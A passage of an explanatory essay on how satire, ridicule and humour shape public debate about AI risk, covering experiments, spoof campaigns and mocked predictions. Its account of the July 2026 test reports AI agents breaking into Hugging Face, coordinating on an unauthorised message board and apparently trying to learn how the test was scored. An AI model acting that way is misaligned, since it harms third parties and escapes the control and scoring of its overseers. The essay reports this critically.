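Six of the seven differences are increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives even if there were no real effects. They therefore used a stricter standard, and only the first figure, the rise of 0.18, met it. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed it, with an adjusted probability of 0.051 against a limit of 0.05. That fall is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it deserves less weight because the larger third experiment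 found a small change in the opposite direction.

MIRI predicted in 2017 that attention to one kind of AI danger would draw attention to related kinds. The rise of 0.18 fits that prediction, though the rise was smaller when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't distract people from AI's present harms, but they provide little evidence about the effect of months of such coverage. Ratings are also a lenient test of distraction, because a participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, while a minister has to divide limited time between issues such as extinction and facial recognition. Participants rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which suggests that many of them weren't using the scale to compare the end of humanity with biased software. The participants were all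 recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle whether talk of existential risk distracts governments and funders. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this version of the argument as a series of premises: such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and turns legislators towards future problems, and so distracts everyone from present harms. The paper accepts that investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. However, one of the paper's writers works for the Future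 of Life Institute, a campaign group, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that no distraction occurs. Researchers could look for it by counting how many parliamentary hearings and research grants dealt with present harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023.

Some critics go further and say that the AI industry made the story up. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story imposed by the industry itself. Companies can profit from the story, but the dates don't fit very well with the claim that they invented it. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, traces the worry to small subcultures of the early 2000s, and Cegłowski was already making fun of it six years before ChatGPT.

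### Six claims that people mocked

The best way to test satire as a correction is to check what happened to the claims it targeted. The table lists six claims about what AI could do, had done or would do, each of which a named person publicly mocked or dismissed at the time. They were chosen to include both claims that failed and claims that held up, so the table can't show how often mockery is right.

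| Claim | Who mocked or dismissed it | How it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People should already be working to stop AI from turning against them | Ng, 2015 | Largely vindicated, though the size of the danger is disputed |
| An AI could hack its way into other systems | Cegłowski, 2016 | Happened in July 2026 |
| AI will have "PhD-level" intelligence | Bender, 2024 | Exceeded in mathematics, but not in everyday reasoning |
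| Automated scientists will solve the climate crisis | Bender and Hanna, 2025 | Had not happened |
| GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems | Yann LeCun, 2025 | False |
| Humanity might be gone within five years | Marcus, 2026 | Undecided |

AI agents have since done the kind of hacking that Cegłowski joked about. On 2 June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended his talk to new readers. The following month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Cegłowski's joke also included a message board, but the agents used theirs to cooperate, not to argue. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not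 to exterminate anyone. The break-in shows that the hacking step in Bostrom's story was realistic, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the story is.

It also reflects badly on the June 2024 podcast episode, in which Bender and her guest, the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib, mocked a Google DeepMind paper that tested Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. The researchers had found early warning signs but no strong dangerous abilities. Alkhatib's funniest target was a test of whether a model could persuade someone to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which he compared with developing nuclear weapons. His mockery was fair, because it is hard to say what a small donation reveals about a catastrophe. But Bender also ridiculed the idea that a program for predicting the next word could have abilities at all. A hacking test measures the danger much more directly than the charity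 test, and two years later there was a real case to compare it with.

The same break-in has made Ng's comparison outdated. He said in 2015 that he didn't know how to work productively on AI turning evil. Investigating how hundreds of agents came to cooperate on an attack is productive work on a very similar problem, and it came after eleven years rather than hundreds. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that Ng still thought talk of extinction was vastly exaggerated. Nothing since then has settled whether he was right about extinction.

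In October 2025, critics rightly mocked an exaggerated claim about AI. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*), which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, objected immediately. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that OpenAI's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun that Slashdot put at the top of its report, *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*.

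Anyone who concluded from the laughter that AI couldn't solve open problems was wrong within thirteen months, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun's joke was about one false announcement, but people can easily remember such a joke as a verdict on the technology. Van Doorn, a customer support worker described by Quanta Magazine (2026) who almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, handled the uncertainty better. In 2024 he took six months off to work on his own problems. He thought he was still better at mathematics than AI but had no idea whether that would be true in a year or in five, so he could see that waiting was risky without believing anyone's forecast.

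Bender and Hanna's record on AI in science is mixed. In 2025 they mocked the idea that a large enough model would work out how to stop climate change, and Bender argued that the obstacles are political and social. No AI had worked out how to stop it by December 2026, and her argument would still apply to a much better model. Hanna's broader objection to automated scientists, "that's not how science works", has held up less well, at least in mathematics.

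The claim about extinction will take longer to test. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper in September 2026 that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario, but he also defended Coxon against false stories about his career and said that some of what Coxon had reported was true. His response is more careful than most ridicule, and it gives readers a way to accept part of a warning.

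### How much does it matter that a claim sounds odd?

Cegłowski argued for trusting the impulse to laugh. If people in robes came to the door and made an unanswerable case that a UFO was on its way, a sensible person would still dismiss them, because everything else about them suggests a cult. He called this the outside view and thought it counted heavily against people who worry about superintelligence. MIRI replied that oddness is evidence only until you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong.

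How well ridicule corrects exaggerated predictions depends on how often odd-sounding predictions come true. If 2 in every 100 come true in a slow-moving field, someone who laughs at all of them is right 98 times. If the field speeds up and 20 in every 100 come true, the same person is wrong ten times as often, even though the jokes are just as funny. Predictions sound odd when they are far from what people are used to, so someone who accurately predicted in 2016 what AI would be like in 2026 would have sounded odd. Laughing at a real danger can also do more harm than briefly taking a false alarm seriously.

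Ridicule is more useful when it pushes a speaker to say something that others can check. Weil's boast was quickly disproved because it was about particular problems, and a mathematician could look up whether someone had already solved them. "PhD-level intelligence" has survived years of mockery because it is too vague to disprove. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis but told someone who wanted their car washed to walk to the car wash, people could cite it as evidence both for and against the claim. Hecklers do more to correct the claim when they ask which degree, in what subject and by when than when they only laugh.

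The Erdős affair began with a post that passed this test. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote on 12 October that GPT-5 was superhuman at searching the literature. He said it had "solved" problem 339 by realising that somebody else had solved it twenty years before. He named the problem and made the joke himself, which left critics little to add. Marcus recounts that Bubeck made the much bigger claim five days later and was trying to take it back by the next day.

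## Do people who warn about AI gain by being funny?

Critics such as Cegłowski used jokes to make fear of AI look silly, but people who are afraid of AI joke too. They have paid for spoof billboards and made up a company that throws asteroids at the Earth. Experiments with scientists' cartoons suggest that gentle humour gets more people to reply and may make a scientist slightly more likeable. Nobody seems to have measured whether a funny warning about AI makes people more worried, or more willing to do anything about it.

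### Dr Devon's cartoons

In October 2020, American researchers showed 2,212 people a screenshot of a Twitter conversation about AI. A fictional scientist, Dr Jamie Devon, had posted a cartoon about self-driving cars, and two fictional users had replied with comments that touched on AI taking people's jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions: one with no joke, one that joked by giving machines human traits, one that was mildly satirical, and one that combined both kinds of humour. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how funny the conversation was, how likeable Dr Devon seemed, and how legitimate and appropriate the conversation was as a source of scientific information.

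All three funny versions amused people more than the plain one did. For each extra point of amusement, people rated Dr Devon about 0.48 points more likeable and the conversation about 0.46 points more legitimate.

Telling the joke probably helped much less than those figures suggest, because the cartoon wasn't very funny. Which version people saw explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in their amusement. That implies a gap of about half a point in amusement between the plain version and the funniest one. Each point of amusement was associated with 0.46 points of legitimacy, so the gain would be less than a quarter of a point. Adding that to the average legitimacy rating of 3.39 would still leave it below the middle of the scale.

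Even this estimate may be too high. The researchers could assign the cartoons at random but not people's amusement, and someone who already trusts scientists may find a scientist's joke funnier. The data did not support models in which liking and legitimacy came before amusement, but the researchers still call the relationship correlational. The calculation also leaves out any harm the joke did in other ways, such as by making Dr Devon look flippant to people who didn't laugh.

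This is the most direct evidence on whether scientists should joke about AI, and it is more encouraging than the advertising research, in which humour makes a source less credible. But the researchers avoided harsh satire in case it backfired, and self-driving cars are much easier to joke about than human extinction. They also collected their data two years before ChatGPT, when fewer people had strong feelings about AI.

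The evidence on whether jokes get people to join in comes from a similar experiment about atoms. In October 2018, researchers showed 1,524 Americans a cartoon in which Dr Devon explained that an atom becomes positively charged when it loses electrons. Some versions had a pun on "positive", which can also mean "certain", and some gave the atoms faces and limbs. People could then type a comment, and 445 left a meaningful one. The table gives approximate percentages, calculated from the published odds.

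| Version of the cartoon | People who commented |
|---|---|
| No joke | 20% |
| Atoms with faces and limbs | 33% |
| Pun | 34% |
| Both | 29% |

The researchers counted real comments instead of asking people what they would do, which makes this better evidence than most research on engagement. Remarks like "funny!" and "well done" were common, so it is less clear that the comments helped anyone understand atoms. Participants also had an empty comment box in front of them, whereas people on Twitter can scroll past. Amusement led to more comments only among people who at least moderately enjoyed hard thinking, so a joke may do little to draw in people who find science tiring.

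### Asteroids, aligners and a chatbot called HUMBERT

On April Fools' Day 2024, a writer called Linch launched a website for Open Asteroid Impact, an imaginary start-up that planned to steer asteroids into the Earth and mine them. Linch explains that the company's mission was asteroid safety, and that it had to move as fast as possible or more dangerous competitors would throw asteroids first. Its initials, OAI, are a hint that the real target is OpenAI.

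Comedians use the term "parallel argument" for applying someone's reasoning to a case where it is obviously absurd. In a cartoon by the climate researcher John Cook, a man out in the winter cold concludes that global warming doesn't exist, then stands in the dark and concludes that the sun doesn't exist. Nautilus describes a 2021 experiment in which funny parallel arguments corrected misinformation about the HPV vaccine better than serious corrections did, and seemed more credible.

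AI companies could reply that the asteroid comparison is unfair because nobody else is trying to drop asteroids on the Earth, while every AI company has rivals who will carry on if it stops. The joke works better against the next step in their argument, that a careful company makes everyone safer by building the product first, because being first doesn't help if the product is dangerous whoever makes it.

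People who worry about AI also mock one another. The Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers is a fake institute that makes fun of alignment research, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals people intend. On its home page, *Who aligns the aligners?*, its makers promise to merge all the other centres, institutes and forums into "one final AI center singularity". They complain that researchers can't agree whether a hostile superintelligence would destroy humanity or "just enslave and torture us forever". According to Hashe, a technology site, the swirls in the logo spell "bullshit".

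Hashe reports that the same team made The Box, a product meant to protect women from AI-generated deepfakes, and thinks alignment researchers often put theoretical risks ahead of real problems. According to The Verge's *Aligning those who align AI, one satirical website at a time*, the site also satirises the ties between people who work on AI safety and the AI companies. The security blogger Alec Muffett linked to the site on 13 September 2025 with a deadpan description, calling it an "absolutely necessary tool for AI policy experts" (Muffett, 2025, *Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers*).

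To reach a wider audience, the makers of Replacement.AI bought billboards in San Francisco and New York in the autumn of 2025 for an imaginary company whose slogan was "Humans no longer necessary". Its main product was HUMBERT, a chatbot for children that shares its name with the child abuser who narrates *Lolita*. On one billboard, the company thanked artists for donating their life's work to its AI. On X, it admitted that AI could now tell people how to build bioweapons but said its users had made a "pinky promise" not to, according to SFist (2025).

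The Decoder's *A parody website mocks the hype and dangers* reported that the makers of Replacement.AI called for stricter regulation but stayed anonymous. A man who gave his name as Chase Hardin told the television station KRON4 that "the punchline is obviously on humanity". The Future of Life Institute's press contact is also named Chase Hardin, and the name appears on Hardin (2026), *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. The shared name may be a clue to who made the site, or another joke. In December 2025, Hoodline's *Castro Reels as 'Replacement.AI' Billboards Declare Humans 'No Longer Necessary'* still called the source of the money an open question.

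The billboard campaign spread widely online. A photograph posted by the influencer Matt Bernstein went viral, and wh313's link, *Replacement.ai*, collected 1,000 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. But many Reddit users missed the joke, according to Landymore in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard*. Their mistake is understandable, because a real company, Artisan, had already advertised with the words "Stop Hiring Humans".

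Visitors who kept clicking eventually reached a form for writing to their representatives about "the issue of unsafe AI development". The reporter in Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* was disappointed to find something so ordinary behind such an elaborate joke. For a campaigner, the form is the most useful part, because it would make the effect of the humour easy to measure. The makers could send visitors at random to either the spoof or a serious page with the same criticisms, and count how many in each group wrote a letter. Nobody seems to have run such a test, but if the true rates were 2 per cent and 1 per cent, about 2,300 visitors to each page would probably be enough to detect the difference.

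The billboards were mostly about children, artists and jobs, which is a sensible way to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. Jokes about those more immediate worries may win support for regulation, but they are unlikely to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

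Similar jokes come from people with something to sell. A viral video of March 2026 showed aged versions of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos promoting Energym, where people who had lost their jobs to AI pedalled exercise bikes to power it. AiCandy, a Belgian video agency, made it with AI (Fortune, 2026). In San Francisco, Abby Connect's billboards invited parents to "calibrate your children in real time". The company's chief executive told Broke-Ass Stuart, a local website, that the campaign was satire. By October 2026 a parody punk band was putting up profane posters against the city's AI advertising (Maxwell, 2026, *San Francisco Artists Fight AI Ad Blitz With Profane Guerrilla Posters*). Someone who saw all of these would have trouble telling which of their makers were worried about AI and which wanted customers.

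### "Just say" how

Comedians who aren't campaigning can also help people who warn about AI by asking them what they mean. In September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news, the American comedian Josh Johnson demanded that experts "just say" how AI would kill everyone. Johnson was making fun of the experts, but he was also asking them for more detail, whereas calling them doomers gives people a reason to stop listening. To answer him, an expert would have to explain what an AI would do, why it would do it and why people would fail to stop it, and listeners could then dispute each part.

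Others made the same demand in earnest. A writer for The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, accepted that AI hackers would cause plenty of damage but complained that Coxon never explained how AI could get from hacking one website to destroying humanity. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought it more important that Coxon hadn't said what people should do about the danger.

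Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to TechSpot. Fortune (2026) reported that he was one of two current employees who publicly supported parts of Coxon's account. His reply would not have satisfied Johnson, because it did not explain how people would die.

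People who warn about AI have a reasonable excuse for not saying exactly how it would cause harm. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play, and similarly nobody can predict exactly what something cleverer than people would do. But the beginner knows the champion is trying to win. An expert who can't say what an AI would do should still be able to explain why it would be an opponent at all, and how it could get enough power to matter. Any specific story will sound like science fiction and attract more jokes, which may be why some experts prefer to stay vague.

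Coxon's post spread very widely without any humour. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up money is a more convincing sign of sincerity than a good joke, though the Daily Wire writer still wondered whether he had an ulterior motive.

### How funny is too funny?

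Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, make up a large part of the movement against AI risk. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. Afterwards, a member argued on effective altruism's online forum that it needed more humour. Critics saw effective altruists as cold and pretentious, and joking about how strange their ideas sound might make them easier to like.

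The member's best examples were small jokes within serious work. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill fills three pages with stick figures, each standing for ten billion future people, then mentions that the full version would take 20,000 pages. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, named his idea of an AI that automates science the "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, and apologised in a footnote. The member also suggested John Oliver's television show as a model, though its humour is much more prominent, and credited it with helping to end unfair bail requirements in New York and introduce rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic.

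Gardiner, a former stand-up comedian, disagreed about Oliver. In his view, every setting has a threshold that a remark must pass to seem funny, and a ceiling above which the speaker seems not to understand the occasion. In a comedy club the threshold is high and the ceiling is very high, while both are low in a talk to colleagues on a dry subject. Gardiner thought MacAskill and Karnofsky had stayed between the two but were close to the ceiling.

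He also argued that comedy is good at exposing the flaws in bad ideas and much worse at winning support for a new one. Oliver's successes fit this, since each involved attacking an existing practice. A warning about AI both criticises what companies are doing and asks governments to do something else. The makers of Replacement.AI seem to have separated the two, putting jokes about the companies on the billboards and using a plain form for the request.

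The member accepted most of this and settled on what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "microhumour", meaning touches that make a reader smile slightly without being jokes. Neither side had data. The experiments with Dr Devon support using small jokes, but only because researchers haven't tested large ones in the same way.

### When comedians stop joking

Comedians can also make a point by suddenly turning serious. In *When Jokes Won't Do*, published on the Blog of the APA, media researchers Andreas Kraxberger and Beer Prakken call this an "affective shift". They collected 14,451 sentences from three American late-night programmes during crises such as the pandemic and the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and scored each by how positive or negative its words were. The average score fell steeply after terrible events and recovered within about a week.

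The researchers admit that this is a crude way to measure comedy. One of the ten sentences rated most positive told viewers who had just high-fived someone over a joke to wash their hands. So the researchers read one monologue closely, Stephen Colbert's after the attack on the Capitol, and found four long stretches in which he stopped joking. Hosts normally turn serious only long enough to explain the news before the next punchline. By staying serious when he told viewers he had "rarely been as upset", Colbert gave them a reason to believe him.

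Kraxberger and Prakken think comedy hosts are more persuasive when they turn serious, but they studied what the hosts said, not how viewers reacted. If they are right, someone who is usually funny can give a warning more persuasively than a researcher who always sounds grave, because the audience will notice the change in tone.

This would be harder to do with AI. When Colbert spoke about the Capitol attack, viewers had already seen it on the news, so he didn't have to convince them that it had happened. A host who stopped joking to warn about extinction would be asking them to worry about something that nobody has seen.

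### What a joke can cost

Participants knew almost nothing about Dr Devon except the title "Dr", so the character had no reputation to lose. The researchers worried that a funny enough person could use the same advantage to enter debates that person knows little about. A well-known expert starts with more authority and could lose some of it. Organisations face the same risk. When people online linked the Future of Life Institute to Replacement.AI, one commenter found the institute's satire hard to trust because its serious statements also sounded like satire. Another critic accused the institute of posing as a group of concerned citizens.

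Jokes about AI risk may also reach mainly people who already agree. The mock alignment centre's home page displays the logos of organisations such as SPAR and CHAI, which are funny only to people who know how many of these groups there are. Sara Yeo, who studies science communication at the University of Utah, told Nautilus that knowing the audience is crucial, because a joke can alienate people or make them feel targeted. Joking among allies still has some value. Researchers who examined placards at Australian school climate strikes suggested that humour might hold a group together and help its members cope with anxiety, and both effects could help people who expect an AI catastrophe.

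The clearest example of a joke being used against the person who told it comes from the website Replacement.AI. In 2015, Sam Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Ten years later, people who wanted AI regulated put the quotation at the top of the testimonials on Replacement.AI, which advertised a fictional company that planned to get rid of humans. They left out his statement in the same interview that, in President Obama's place, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety.
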